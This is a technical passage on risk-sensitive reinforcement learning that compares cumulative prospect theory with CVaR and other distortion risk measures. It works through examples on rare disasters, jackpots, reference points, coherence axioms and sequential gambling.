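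The weighting curve undoes the solution. The chance of winning at least 2ⁿ is 2^(1−n), so the decision weight of that prize is w⁺(2^(1−n)) − w⁺(2^(−n)). Writing a for the utility exponent and using the small-probability approximation, Blavatskyy (2005), in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, reduced the CPT value to

$$(2^{\gamma}-1)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{(a-\gamma)n}.$$

The sum is finite only if the utility exponent a is less than γ. With a = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, each term is about 21% larger than the one before, so the sum is infinite and the agent would pay any price to play. In six of the eight studies that Blavatskyy compared, a was also greater than γ.

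A lottery can have an infinite CPT value even if its mean is finite, so the problem isn't limited to the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite mean and which no casino could offer. *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Rieger and Wang, 2006) constructs such a lottery. It also proves that the problem can't arise for any lottery with a finite mean if, for both gains and losses, the utility exponent is below the curvature parameter of the weighting function.

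The coin game becomes an example if each extra toss multiplies the prize by 1.7 instead of 2, which makes the mean 5.7 ducats. With the 1992 estimates, successive terms of the CPT value still grow by about 4.5% per toss, so the value is infinite. If every prize becomes a debt, the terms shrink by about 1.1% per toss because δ is larger than γ, and the total is finite. The agent considers the debt game about as bad as a certain loss of 92 ducats, which is 16 times the average debt. If a first coin toss decides whether the player faces prizes or debts, the infinite value of the prizes outweighs the finite value of the debts, so the CPT agent accepts the combined game for any λ, while an agent using CVaR at level 0.05 refuses it.

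In the original doubling game, the debts are also infinitely bad, because each toss adds a term about 14% larger than the last. A game with both prizes and debts therefore has no CPT value, since one infinity can't be subtracted from another. Limiting the number of tosses makes the value finite. If a coin flip decides whether the outcome is a prize or a debt, the agent refuses a game that stops after at most 19 tosses but accepts one that stops after at most 20. In the 20-toss game, the largest prize and largest debt are each about a million, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance.

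Most reinforcement-learning tasks have some such limit, since rewards and episodes are usually bounded, and Rieger and Wang list bounded outcomes first among their remedies. They are wary of this remedy when someone is searching for the best distribution rather than scoring a given one, because the search may lead to the very distributions that cause the problem. A learning agent searches in this way, and a casino gambler does something similar by choosing when to leave. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, show that a CPT gambler may enter a game with losing odds because a suitable exit plan creates a small chance of a large win, though the gambler stays out if the odds are bad enough.

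The other remedies change the objective. Designers can cap the utility function, keep its exponent below γ, or choose a weighting curve with a finite slope at zero. Keeping the exponent low doesn't help with Prelec's curve, which falls more slowly than any power of p as p approaches zero, so the doubling game has infinite value for every positive exponent.

Much therefore depends on whether the utility exponent is above γ. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers. Its averages translate into utility exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. The average sensitivity to probability, which corresponds to γ and δ, is 0.68. The gain exponent is just below that figure and the loss exponent just above it, so the St. Petersburg debts are infinitely bad, the prizes are only finitely good, and the disaster outweighs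 the jackpot. The table applies these averages to the two unequal gambles from earlier, with the same weighting curve for gains and losses and a λ of 1.955.

| Estimates | Smallest 1% jackpot that justifies risking 1 point | Smallest one-in-a-million jackpot that justifies a 1% risk of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-maximizing agent | 99 | 1,000,000 |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 63 | 93,000 |
| The same, with λ = 1.955 | 54 | 79,000 |
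| The same, with λ = 2.25 and both curvatures at 0.69 | 92 | 325,000 |
| Averages from Imai and colleagues, λ = 1.955 | 288 | 3,800,000 |

With the averages in the last row, the agent is more cautious in both gambles than one that maximizes the mean. This doesn't show that the gambling is peculiar to the 1992 estimates, because the averages come from different studies and needn't describe any one person. Imai and colleagues found that study characteristics explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity, and they mention that experiments rarely include extreme probabilities. The difference between 0.67 and 0.68 determines whether a jackpot gains or loses importance as it becomes rarer, but it is well within the error of either number.

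### The argument that overweighting makes agents safe

The hope that the curve will keep an agent away from catastrophes rests on an argument with four premises.

1. The curve gives a very improbable worst outcome more than its true weight.
2. The disaster is that worst outcome, and the agent counts it as a loss.
3. The agent will therefore give up more to avoid the disaster than a mean-maximizing agent would.
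4. The curve does nothing elsewhere that draws the agent back towards the dangerous option.

If all four hold, an agent trained on CPT will choose safer policies than one trained on the mean.

With the 1992 estimates, the first three premises hold when a disaster is the only rare outcome and the reference point makes it a loss. For probabilities below 1%, the premises rely on extrapolation.

The argument fails at its last premise. The curve overweights the best outcome as well as the worst, and in the 1992 estimates it overweights the best one more. If the dangerous option also has a rare jackpot, the agent becomes both more afraid of the disaster and more attracted to the jackpot, and the shape of the curve doesn't determine which effect is larger. The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that overweighting makes an agent more cautious about options whose only rare outcome is a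 disaster.

Defenders of CPT can reasonably reply that nobody proposes to train an agent on the weighting curve alone. CPT also includes loss aversion, which makes it more cautious than maximizing the mean when the disaster and the jackpot are similarly rare and their probabilities are ordinary. At a probability of 1%, the jackpot's weight is only 1.39 times the disaster's, while λ multiplies the disaster's value by 2.25. The agent therefore accepts the gamble only if the jackpot is at least 72% larger than the disaster, whereas a mean-maximizing agent would accept one that was barely larger. At 1 in 1,000, the jackpot must still be 36% larger. Experiments have measured people's choices at or near these probabilities, and a designer whose system crashes once in a thousand episodes may care very little about what happens at 1 in 26,000.

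That reply holds only if the jackpot is about as common as the disaster, however, which depends on the agent's environment. In the gamble with a 1% chance of losing 100, the disaster has an ordinary probability and λ is at its full 2.25, yet the agent accepts even when the expected gain from the jackpot is less than a tenth of the expected loss. To make the agent as careful as one that maximizes the mean, λ would have to be about 18. If the jackpot were a thousand times rarer and a thousand times larger, λ would have to be about 118.

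## How the reference point changes what counts as a disaster

Loss aversion can discourage an agent from risking a disaster only if the disaster counts as a loss, which depends on the reference point. CPT doesn't specify a reference point, so the designer has to choose one, and a choice that looks neutral can make all returns count as gains or all count as losses.

With a reference point of zero, the task's reward scheme determines which outcomes count as losses. Some training tasks give the agent a point for every step it survives, so an agent that crashes almost at once still ends with a small gain. Others subtract a point for every step until the agent reaches its goal, so even a perfect run is a loss. Shifting all returns by a constant can turn gains into losses or the reverse. The mean and CVaR of every policy would shift by the same constant, so agents that maximize either one would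 choose as before, but a CPT agent might choose differently.

People react to such shifts too. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students to compare two coin tosses. The first lost 20 dollars or won 50. The second lost 50 dollars or won an amount that the students chose to make the two tosses equally attractive. The median answer was 112 dollars, so they wanted to win 62 dollars more to make up for a loss that was 30 dollars larger. When the experimenters added 70 dollars to every fixed amount, so that nobody could lose money, the students wanted only 29 dollars more.

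Researchers have not agreed on how to choose the reference point for a machine. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Resource Allocation with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2025) suggests using an acquired or expected operating level, which may differ between applications. Lepel and Barakat say that designers typically learn the reference point from data about the people concerned. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) calls the choice a challenge in reinforcement learning and estimates the CPT value without a reference point.

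Lepel and Barakat also varied the reference point of an agent trading Bitcoin, and lower reference points gave higher CPT scores. Lowering the reference point raises the CPT value of any given set of returns, so the scores would rise even if the agent traded in exactly the same way. To see whether the choice of reference point matters, we have to look at how the agent trades.

With the 1992 estimates, the three delivery routes keep the same order whether the reference point is −100, 10 or 120, with the jackpot route first, the steady route second and the crash route last. But suppose a fourth route earns 10 points on 98 trips in 100, loses 90 on one and earns 110 on one. Its mean is 10, the same as the steady route's.

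| Reference point | Returns count as | Choice with the Tversky-Kahneman curves | Choice with Prelec's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | all gains | steady route | fourth route |
| 10 | gains and losses | steady route | steady route |
| 120 | all losses | fourth route | steady route |

Every row uses the same utility function and Prelec's curve with an exponent of 0.65 for both gains and losses. A mean-maximizing agent is indifferent in every row, and an agent using CVaR at level 0.05 always takes the steady route.

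### When every return is a gain

CPT accumulates gains from the best outcome downward, so the worst outcome receives whatever weight is left at the end. If its probability is p, that weight is

$$1 - w^+(1-p).$$

The disaster's weight now depends on the probability weighting curve near certainty, while the jackpot's still depends on the curve near zero. Loss aversion no longer applies because no outcome is below the reference point.

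| Probability of the outcome | Worst, Tversky-Kahneman | Best, Tversky-Kahneman | Worst, Prelec | Best, Prelec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.8% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.036% | 0.022% | 0.013% | 0.40% |

When an agent's returns are all gains, the Tversky-Kahneman curve always gives the worst outcome more weight than an equally rare best one. For a small probability p, the worst outcome's weight is close to p^γ/γ and the best outcome's is close to p^γ, so the ratio approaches 1/γ, or 1.64. With Prelec's curve, the two weights are equal at a probability of about 4%, and below that the best outcome weighs more. At one in a million, it has 32 times the weight of the worst. The agent therefore leans towards caution under the Tversky-Kahneman curve, but towards gambling on rare outcomes under Prelec's.

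When a disaster counts as a small gain instead of a loss, loss aversion no longer applies, but at a probability of 1% this makes little difference. A disaster that counts as a loss has a weight of 4.0%, which becomes 8.9% when multiplied by the loss aversion factor of 2.25. If the same disaster counts as a small gain, the probability weighting curve alone gives it 8.8%. The two figures are close by coincidence, and the match disappears for rarer disasters. The next table returns to the gamble in which an agent either gains c or, rarely, loses L. In the columns for a low reference point, the reference point is so far below every return that the utility function is almost a straight line over the relevant range.

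| Probability of the disaster | Tversky-Kahneman, reference at the start | Tversky-Kahneman, low reference | Prelec, reference at the start | Prelec, low reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88 | 42 | 21 | 89 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,100 | 2,800 | 209 | 7,900 |

*Largest loss the agent will risk, as a multiple of the gain.*

Lowering the reference point makes the Tversky-Kahneman agent more cautious and the Prelec agent less cautious, by a factor of 38 in the last row. Both still refuse far smaller losses than a mean-maximizing agent would.

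Two gambles in the 1992 data give some reason to doubt that the worst outcome should get as much weight as Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives it, though two are too few to be conclusive. The median student valued a 99% chance of 200 dollars at 188 dollars and a 99% chance of 400 at 377. Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curve gives 180 and 360, so it exaggerates how much the students minded the 1% chance of getting nothing. Prelec's curve, which puts less weight on the worst outcome, gives 189 and 378 with the same utility function.

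### When every return is a loss

Suppose an agent must choose between a certain loss of 95 and a gamble that loses 100 with probability 0.97 and otherwise loses nothing. The gamble loses 97 on average, so a mean-maximizing agent chooses the certain loss. An agent using CVaR at level 0.05 does too, because the worst 5% of the gamble's outcomes are all losses of 100.

With a reference point of zero, the CPT agent rejects a certain loss of 90 in favor of a gamble with a 97% chance of losing 100 and a 3% chance of losing nothing. Loss aversion doesn't affect this choice because it multiplies the value of both options by 2.25. The weight on losing 100 is w⁻(0.97) = 0.890, so the agent treats the 3% chance of escape as if it were 11%. It therefore considers the gamble about as bad as a certain loss of 88. The escape is the rare outcome here, and overweighting it leads the agent to risk the larger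 loss.

*ABI Approach* (2024), a study of decision biases that follows Kahneman, gives two reasons why people gamble in such cases. Diminishing sensitivity makes a certain loss of $9,500 hurt more than 95% as much as a loss of $10,000, and people weight a 95% chance of losing at only about 85%. With the 1992 estimates, the second reason is much stronger, since the smaller loss hurts 95.6% as much as the larger under the utility function. In the choice between 95 and 100, an agent with the same utility function and true probabilities accepts the certain loss, while an agent with the weighting curve and linear utility still gambles.

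The weighting curve makes the CPT agent risk too much for a small chance of escaping a certain loss, but only up to a limit. For a 3% chance of escaping a certain loss of 95, the agent will risk losing at most about 108, whereas a mean-maximizing agent would risk almost 98.

A rare disaster also keeps its extra weight when all returns are losses. At a probability of 1%, the Tversky-Kahneman curve gives the worst outcome a weight of 4.0%, as before, and the best outcome 5.5%. With no loss aversion to offset the best outcome's larger weight, this agent takes the fourth route when the reference point is 120. Prelec's curve swaps the weights it gave the two outcomes for gains. The worst outcome now gets 6.7% and the best 4.9%, so the agent that gambled when all returns were gains becomes cautious.

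### Caution and desperation without a weighting curve

The mean-maximizing agents that Chen studied play safe while things go well and gamble when ruin is close, even though they don't distort probabilities. An observer could mistake this behavior for probability distortion. The agents discount later rewards. Each one occupies a position on a line, with the inescapable catastrophe at zero, and repeatedly chooses between a safe step and a risky one.

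In one growing environment, the safe step gains 1 point. The risky step gains 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. Although the risky step always has the higher average gain, the best policy takes the safe step in the 30 positions nearest the catastrophe, where a single loss of 30 would trigger it. The agent gives up some immediate reward there to reach positions where it can survive a loss.

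In a declining environment, the safe step loses 16 points. The risky step gains 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, so it loses 18 on average. The best policy takes the risky step in the 16 positions nearest the catastrophe, because the safe step from there leads straight to catastrophe and only a risky win can postpone it. The agent can't escape for good, since both steps lose points on average, but discounting makes a later catastrophe less bad than an earlier one.

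Chen computed the best policies for 495 configurations of the problem. In all 69 configurations that were in decline, the agent gambled in the positions nearest the catastrophe. Agents that learned by trial and error over 500,000 episodes, without being told how the steps worked, reproduced the pattern in the two examples above. The environment can also produce apparent loss aversion. With wins and losses of equal size, a winning probability of 0.65 and a discount factor of 0.95, a loss far from the catastrophe lowered the value of the agent's position 2.14 times as much as a win raised it. This ratio is close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, but Chen warns against reading it as an estimate of the psychological parameter.

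The problems have one dimension, two actions and a single catastrophe, and Chen leaves deep reinforcement learning to future work. They can't explain why any particular trained agent is cautious, but they show that desperation near a disaster is no better evidence of probability weighting than caution is.

Utility can also produce the pattern. Lepel and Barakat trained a CPT agent to choose between a certain 2 points and an even chance of 5 or nothing, and it took the certain 2. When they reversed the signs, it chose an even chance of losing 5 or nothing over a certain loss of 2. In both cases it chose the option with the lower mean. The agent's weighting curve underweights a probability of one half, but its utility function, with an exponent of 0.6, would produce both choices even without probability weighting. Isolating the curve's effect requires training a second agent on the same task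 with the same utility function and reference point, but with w(p) = p. The comparison is cleaner still if the choice ends after one step, because that removes the future rewards that drive Chen's results.

### Reference points that move during an episode

So far, the reference point has stayed fixed at the value the designer chose. *An economic decision-making model of anticipated surprise with dynamic expectation* (2021) points out that prospect theory assumes a fixed reference point even for problems with several stages, which allows the stages to be collapsed into a single gamble. If the reference point moves between stages, they can't be collapsed this way, and it is unclear how prospect theory should handle the problem.

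With a fixed reference point, an agent that has already lost points still counts that loss in its next choice. Suppose it is 95 points below its reference point and can stake another 5 on a 3% chance of winning back all 95. This is the earlier choice between losing 95 for certain and a 97% chance of losing 100, so the CPT agent takes the bet. If the reference point moves to the agent's current position, the same bet becomes a 3% chance of gaining 95 against a 97% chance of losing 5. Loss aversion now applies to the stake but not to the prize, so the agent refuses unless the prize is at least 149 points.

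Earlier losses also make the agent less cautious about a new disaster. An agent at its reference point that stands to gain 1 point will accept a 1% chance of losing up to 14 points. If it is 95 points down and keeps its original reference point, it will risk losing up to about 25. The extra point now reduces its losses, which it values more than a new gain, and diminishing sensitivity makes the further loss matter less to it. If the reference point moves to its current position, the limit returns to 14.

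Lowering the reference point as the agent loses can help avoid disasters, because the agent no longer gambles just to get back to where it started. However, it still overvalues rare jackpots, and it treats every new position as a fresh start, so a long series of setbacks doesn't by itself make it more careful. With a fixed reference point, the agent has to know how far behind it is. Lepel and Barakat prove that a policy needs only the total reward so far, the current situation and the time step. An agent that sees only its current situation may be unable to follow the best CPT policy.

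The reference point could also follow what the agent expects. If it tracks the agent's average return during training, a return of 10 is a gain when the average is 5 and a loss once the average reaches 15. The objective then changes as the agent improves, even if the environment doesn't. The anticipated-surprise model instead uses the expected value of the outcomes at the next branch, and the curvature of its surprise function reproduces people's different attitudes to likely and unlikely outcomes. Designers can't simply put that reference point into the CPT formula. A certain outcome equals its own expected value, so certain ruin and certain success would both score zero.

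## What CVaR guarantees and what it overlooks

CVaR doesn't require the designer to choose a reference point. It also has a mathematical property, coherence, that the inverse-S curve lacks. But CVaR at level 0.05 can rank a policy with a small chance of catastrophe above one whose worst outcome is mild.

### One function for both tails

Researchers usually write distortion risk measures for losses, so let L be the return with its sign reversed. The measure applies an increasing function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, to the probability that the loss exceeds each level x:

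$$\rho_g(L) = \int_0^{\infty} g\big(P(L>x)\big)\,dx \;-\; \int_{-\infty}^{0} \Big(1-g\big(P(L>x)\big)\Big)\,dx.$$

A lower score is better. For CVaR at level α, the function is

$$g(t) = \min(t/\alpha,\; 1),$$

and the CVaR of the return is −ρ_g(L). Wang and Yu (2026), in *Submodular Risk Measures*, use this form for financial losses, and Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, use it for teams of learning agents.

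Lepel and Barakat prove that every distortion risk measure is a CPT value with untransformed outcomes, w⁻ = g and

$$w^+(t) = 1 - g(1-t).$$

If the best outcome has probability t, all worse outcomes together have probability 1 − t and receive weight g(1 − t), leaving 1 − g(1 − t) for the best outcome. Under CVaR, g reaches 1 when its argument reaches α. At level α = 0.05, a best outcome with probability up to 95% therefore gets no weight, which is why the size of the jackpot never affected the CVaR agent's choices in earlier examples.

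If g is instead the Tversky-Kahneman curve with δ = 0.69, it overweights both tails. A 1% disaster gets a weight of 4.0% and a 1% jackpot gets 5.5%, the same weights as when every return was a loss. Some reinforcement-learning work uses such a curve without the rest of CPT. Shen and colleagues list one, called CPW, alongside CVaR as a possible distortion.

CPT doesn't require the link between w⁺ and g. For a 50% chance of a gain, the link gives a weight of 0.546, while Tversky and Kahneman's separate curve for gains gives 0.421. For a 1% chance, both weights are about 0.055, so the results below for rare outcomes also apply, at least roughly, to their 1992 estimates.

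### The four axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure "coherent" if it has all four.

- **Monotonicity.** If one loss is at least as large as another whatever happens, its score is at least as high.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a certain loss of c raises the score by c.
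- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- **Subadditivity.** The score of two losses together is never higher than the sum of their separate scores.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that robots should use measures with these properties. They imagine an agency that lets a robot operate only if its owner deposits enough money to cover the potential costs, and they treat the deposit as the risk score. If a robot incurs an extra fixed charge, the deposit should rise by that amount. If all costs double, so should the deposit. Running two robots together should never require more than the two separate deposits combined, because one may do well when the other fails.

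They give examples of what goes wrong with other risk measures. Suppose four disturbances are equally likely. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on which occurs, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but a robot that minimizes the mean plus the variance picks the second, because its costs vary less. Value-at-risk, the quantile at which the tail begins, doesn't depend on how large the costs are beyond that point. In another of their examples, minimizing it selects a controller with a 20% chance of costing 10 billion over one that never costs more than 3. Minimizing CVaR selects the safer controller.

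The mean and the worst case also satisfy all four axioms, so coherence alone doesn't determine how cautious an agent should be. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage if it considered only the worst case.

### Why the curve must be concave

A distortion risk measure satisfies the first three axioms for any increasing g. Whether it also satisfies subadditivity depends on the shape of g. Suppose two accidents each cost 1 point and have probability t. At least one happens with probability t + h, and both happen with probability t − h. Separately they score 2g(t), and together they score g(t + h) + g(t − h). For pooling never to count as worse, we need

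$$g(t+h) + g(t-h) \le 2g(t)$$

for every t and h, which means that g must be concave. Wirch and Hardy (2006), in *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance*, prove that concavity is also sufficient, so a distortion risk measure is coherent exactly when g is concave. In terms of outcomes, the weight per unit of probability must never fall as outcomes get worse. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) calls this schedule of weights the spectrum.

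CVaR passes because its g rises at a slope of 1/α and then stays flat. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that the measures satisfying their axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. Their list has two further axioms, but every distortion risk measure satisfies those, so every distortion risk measure that passes is such an average. They use the name "distortion risk metric" only for the coherent ones, so their recommendation doesn't extend to the inverse-S curve.

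Coherence also gives an agent some protection against wrong probabilities. Any coherent measure equals the worst expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at level 0.05, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the designers estimated. If the designers put the chance of a crash at 1 in 1,000 and it is really 1 in 100, the policy's true mean return can't be lower than its CVaR score, provided they haven't underestimated any other outcome by more than a factor of 20. This guarantee doesn't cover disasters to which they gave zero probability. It also applies only to the score of a whole episode. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent that maximizes CVaR at each step can miss the policy with the best CVaR overall.

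The inverse-S curve provides no such bound, because its extra weight on rare jackpots can make its score better than the mean.

### Where the inverse-S curve breaks coherence

The Tversky-Kahneman curve for losses is concave up to a probability of about 0.45 and convex above it. Rare losses lie in the concave part, so they satisfy the axiom. For example, suppose two accidents each have a 1% chance of losing 1 point and never happen together. Their separate scores add up to 0.079, but their combined score is 0.062, so pooling them lowers the measured risk.

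When losses are likely, however, the curve can give two robots a higher score together than separately. Suppose each robot loses 1 point with probability 0.9, and at least one of them always loses, so both lose with probability 0.8. They score 2 × g(0.9) = 1.55 separately and g(1) + g(0.8) = 1.67 together. Each robot alone has a 10% chance of losing nothing, which the curve weights as about 23%. Pooling removes that chance and the reduction in score that came with it. If the agency used this curve to set deposits, an owner could reduce the total by registering the robots under two names. CVaR at level 0.05 gives a total of 2 whether the robots are scored separately or together.

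Rare gains break the axiom too. Suppose an agent can choose between one free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 1% and two free half-stake tickets in the same draw, each paying 50 with probability 1%. Only one ticket can win. Either choice is worth 1 on average. The single ticket scores 5.5. The pair gives a 2% chance of 50, which gets a weight of 8.5% and scores only 4.3, so the agent prefers the single ticket. Adding the CPT utility function doesn't reverse this preference, even though diminishing sensitivity favors the smaller prizes. With the 1992 estimates for gains, the pair is still worth about 20% less than the single ticket.

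In both examples the two positions offset each other, because whenever one robot escapes or one ticket wins, the other doesn't. *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures* (2024) studies a condition on g that it calls dual subadditivity. This condition is weaker than concavity but is enough for subadditivity when losses move in opposite directions. The inverse-S curve fails even this condition, which requires a 2% chance of a gain to get at least twice the weight of a 1% chance. Here the weights are 8.5% and 5.5%.

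Risk measures that use the inverse-S curve of CPT are also hard to optimize when the distribution of outcomes is itself uncertain. *Optimizing distortion riskmetrics with distributional uncertainty* (2020) lists this curve among the distortions that make a measure non-convex, and in 2020 researchers had solved the optimization problem for only special cases of such measures.

None of these failures comes from overweighting rare disasters. A designer could use g(t) = t^0.69, which nearly matches the Tversky-Kahneman curve for losses close to zero but is concave everywhere. A one-in-a-million disaster would still get a weight 72 times its probability, while a jackpot with a 1% chance would get a weight of only 0.69%. The drawback is that this function's slope is infinite at zero. According to *Coherent risk measures and uniform integrability* (2024), a coherent distortion measure is finite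 for every loss with a finite mean only if g has a bounded slope. Under t^0.69, the coin game in which each extra toss multiplies the debt by 1.7 has an infinite risk score, although the average debt is 5.7. CVaR's slope never exceeds 1/α, so at level 0.05 its score for the same game is at most 20 times the average debt.

### A catastrophe hidden among ordinary losses

CVaR averages everything inside the tail, and it can therefore treat a catastrophe as interchangeable with a larger number of ordinary bad outcomes. Consider two policies that usually lose nothing:

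- **Policy A** loses 10 with probability 5%.
- **Policy B** loses 4,000 with probability 0.01% and 1 with probability 4.99%.

At level 0.05, the tail contains exactly the losing episodes. Policy A scores −10. Policy B scores

$$-\frac{0.0001 \times 4{,}000 + 0.0499 \times 1}{0.05} = -9.0,$$

so the CVaR agent chooses the policy that can lose 4,000. It would keep doing so until the catastrophe cost about 4,500.

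With a reference point of zero and the 1992 estimates, the CPT agent scores A at −1.9 and B at −6.0, so it chooses A. It would choose B only if the catastrophic loss were less than about 970. The probability weights explain the choice of A, since an agent with the same utility function and the true probabilities would choose B.

This is consistent with the earlier result that CVaR at level 0.05 exaggerates a one-in-10,000 loss more than CPT does. An agent's choice between a catastrophe and frequent small losses depends on how much more the rule exaggerates one than the other. CVaR multiplies the probability of both by 20, while CPT multiplies the probability of the catastrophe by 17 and the chance of losing 10 under policy A by only 2.2.

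If the catastrophe's loss were 4,501, the two policies would have the same mean and the same CVaR. Policy B would be policy A with its losses spread further apart, and anyone who maximizes expected utility and dislikes risk would choose A. Economists call this second-order stochastic dominance of A over B. Wirch and Hardy prove that a distortion measure always assigns different values to two such policies only if g is strictly concave. CVaR's g has two straight segments, so rearranging losses within the tail doesn't change CVaR if the tail's average stays the same.

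### Everything outside the tail

CVaR at level 0.05 ignores gains outside the tail, so an agent using it is indifferent between policy A and a version of A that wins 1,000 in every episode that has no loss. Monotonicity still holds, because it requires only that the better policy not score worse.

The agent may also give up too much average return to improve the tail. It prefers a certain loss of 9 per episode to policy A, because a CVaR of −9 is better than −10, even though policy A loses only 0.5 per episode on average. The CPT agent prefers policy A by a wide margin. So when ordinary losses fill the tail, a CVaR agent can be more cautious about them than a designer wants while giving too little weight to the catastrophe among them.

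### Lowering the level

A defender of CVaR can answer that α was set too high. Designers who care about events with a probability of one in 10,000 shouldn't average over the worst 5% of episodes. In this example, a small reduction is enough, since the agent switches to policy A once α is below about 4.4%.

The last column of the table shows the largest certain loss an agent would accept on every episode to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 4,000, if nothing else could go wrong.

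| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Choice | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.5 | −0.45 | B | 0.4 |
| CPT, 1992 estimates | −1.9 | −6.0 | A | 2.9 |
| CVaR at level 5% | −10 | −9.0 | B | 8 |
| CVaR at level 1% | −10 | −41 | A | 40 |
| CVaR at level 0.1% | −10 | −401 | A | 400 |
| CVaR at level 0.01% | −10 | −4,000 | A | 4,000 |

At level 0.01%, the agent would accept a certain loss of almost 4,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 4,000. The CPT agent also avoids policy B, but without accepting anywhere near so large a loss. Using level 1% only moves the blind spot to rarer events. If we divide every probability in the two policies by five, CVaR at level 1% gives them scores of −10 and −9.0, and the agent again chooses the policy that risks catastrophe.

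A low level also makes CVaR insensitive to how likely a disaster is. CVaR at level 0.01% gives the same score to a policy that loses 4,000 once in 10,000 episodes and to one that loses it in every second episode, because in both cases the worst 0.01% of episodes are all disasters. An agent that crashes often early in training can't improve its score by crashing less until crashes become rarer than the chosen level. The level therefore has to be high enough that making disasters rarer improves the score, but low enough that ordinary losses don't dominate the average, and choosing it well requires a fairly good idea of the disaster's probability. CVaR is also harder to estimate at low levels because few of the sampled episodes fall in the tail, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* explains.

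The theorem about weighted averages suggests a way to avoid some of these problems. Suppose the objective puts 99% of its weight on the mean and 1% on CVaR at level 0.01%. Policy A then scores −0.6 and policy B −40.4, so the agent avoids the catastrophe. It would give up about 40 units of reward to remove the one-in-10,000 risk, compared with 4,000 under CVaR alone. Including the mean also rewards the agent for improving ordinary episodes and making frequent crashes less frequent. The measure is still coherent and gives rare jackpots slightly less weight than their probability. However, the designer must choose the mixing weights as well as the CVaR level, and the CVaR part still depends on a very small share of the samples.

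### Irreversible harm

The case for coherence assumes that gains can make up for losses. Majumdar and Pavone begin by requiring that all costs be expressed in money, which suits repairs and wasted fuel. Some of the axioms are harder to defend when the loss is a death, because no amount of money can undo it.

Translation invariance lets a certain gain of 10 offset 10 points of risk. An agent that earns enough on its ordinary trips can therefore take a larger chance of disaster without a worse risk score. Positive homogeneity means that doubling a loss doubles its risk score, which can understate the harm when a loss crosses a threshold. A company with reserves of 100 can survive a loss of 60 but not one of 120, so doubling the loss more than doubles the harm. Designers concerned about this can use a convex risk measure, a wider class that Wang and Yu also study. It keeps monotonicity, translation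 invariance and a reward for diversification, but doesn't require scores to grow in proportion to losses. They could also add a large penalty for ruin to the return and then apply a coherent measure, but choosing the penalty would then be the difficult part.

Subadditivity is easier to defend when someone can actually choose between separate risks and pooled ones. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that it applies to low-level control, where a humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning over and another for looking away from its target but can't carry out those tasks separately. For irreversible harm, it matters more whether failures coincide. Suppose two safety systems each have a 1% chance of failing, at a cost of 100. CVaR at level 0.05 gives a loss of 40 whether they never fail together or always do, because both cases fit inside the tail. *Coherent distortion risk measures* says one would expect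 a reasonable measure to give a lower score to the less strongly linked pair. The inverse-S curve does, giving 6.2 for separate failures and 7.9 for joint ones. It can distinguish them because it is strictly concave at low probabilities, so t^0.69, which is also strictly concave there, has the same advantage.

Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to question some of the axioms, but it doesn't justify the way the inverse-S curve violates them. The curve breaks subadditivity because it overweights small chances of escaping a likely loss and of winning a jackpot, and someone who fears an irreversible disaster has no reason to overweight either.

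## Agents that make many decisions in a row

In the examples so far, the odds were fixed and the agent could only choose among them. An agent that acts many times in an episode also influences the odds, because its policy determines how likely each return is. By choosing when to stop, it can create a small chance of a large return, even in a task where no single action offers one.

### A lottery made of coin tosses

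Suppose an agent can bet 1 point on a fair coin up to five times and can stop at any time. The reference point is its starting total. With the 1992 estimates, a CPT agent refuses a single toss, because a loss counts for more than an equally likely gain. But it could also plan to stop if it loses the first toss and, if it wins, to keep betting until the fifth round or until its winnings are gone. The mean is still zero, but the outcomes are now lopsided, with a loss of at most 1 point and a gain of up to 5.

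| Final total | True probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 35.4% |
| 0 | 31.3% | not needed, as the utility is zero |
| +1 | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| +3 | 9.4% | 8.2% |
| +5 | 3.1% | 13.1% |

The economist Nicholas Barberis analysed this casino in *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2012). The weights in the table use the parameters from one of his examples, with a utility exponent of 0.95, both curvatures at 0.5 and λ at 1.5. With these parameters, the plan has a CPT value of 0.34, so the agent prefers it to staying out. The best outcome is weighted at about four times its true probability, and the likely loss at only 0.7 times.

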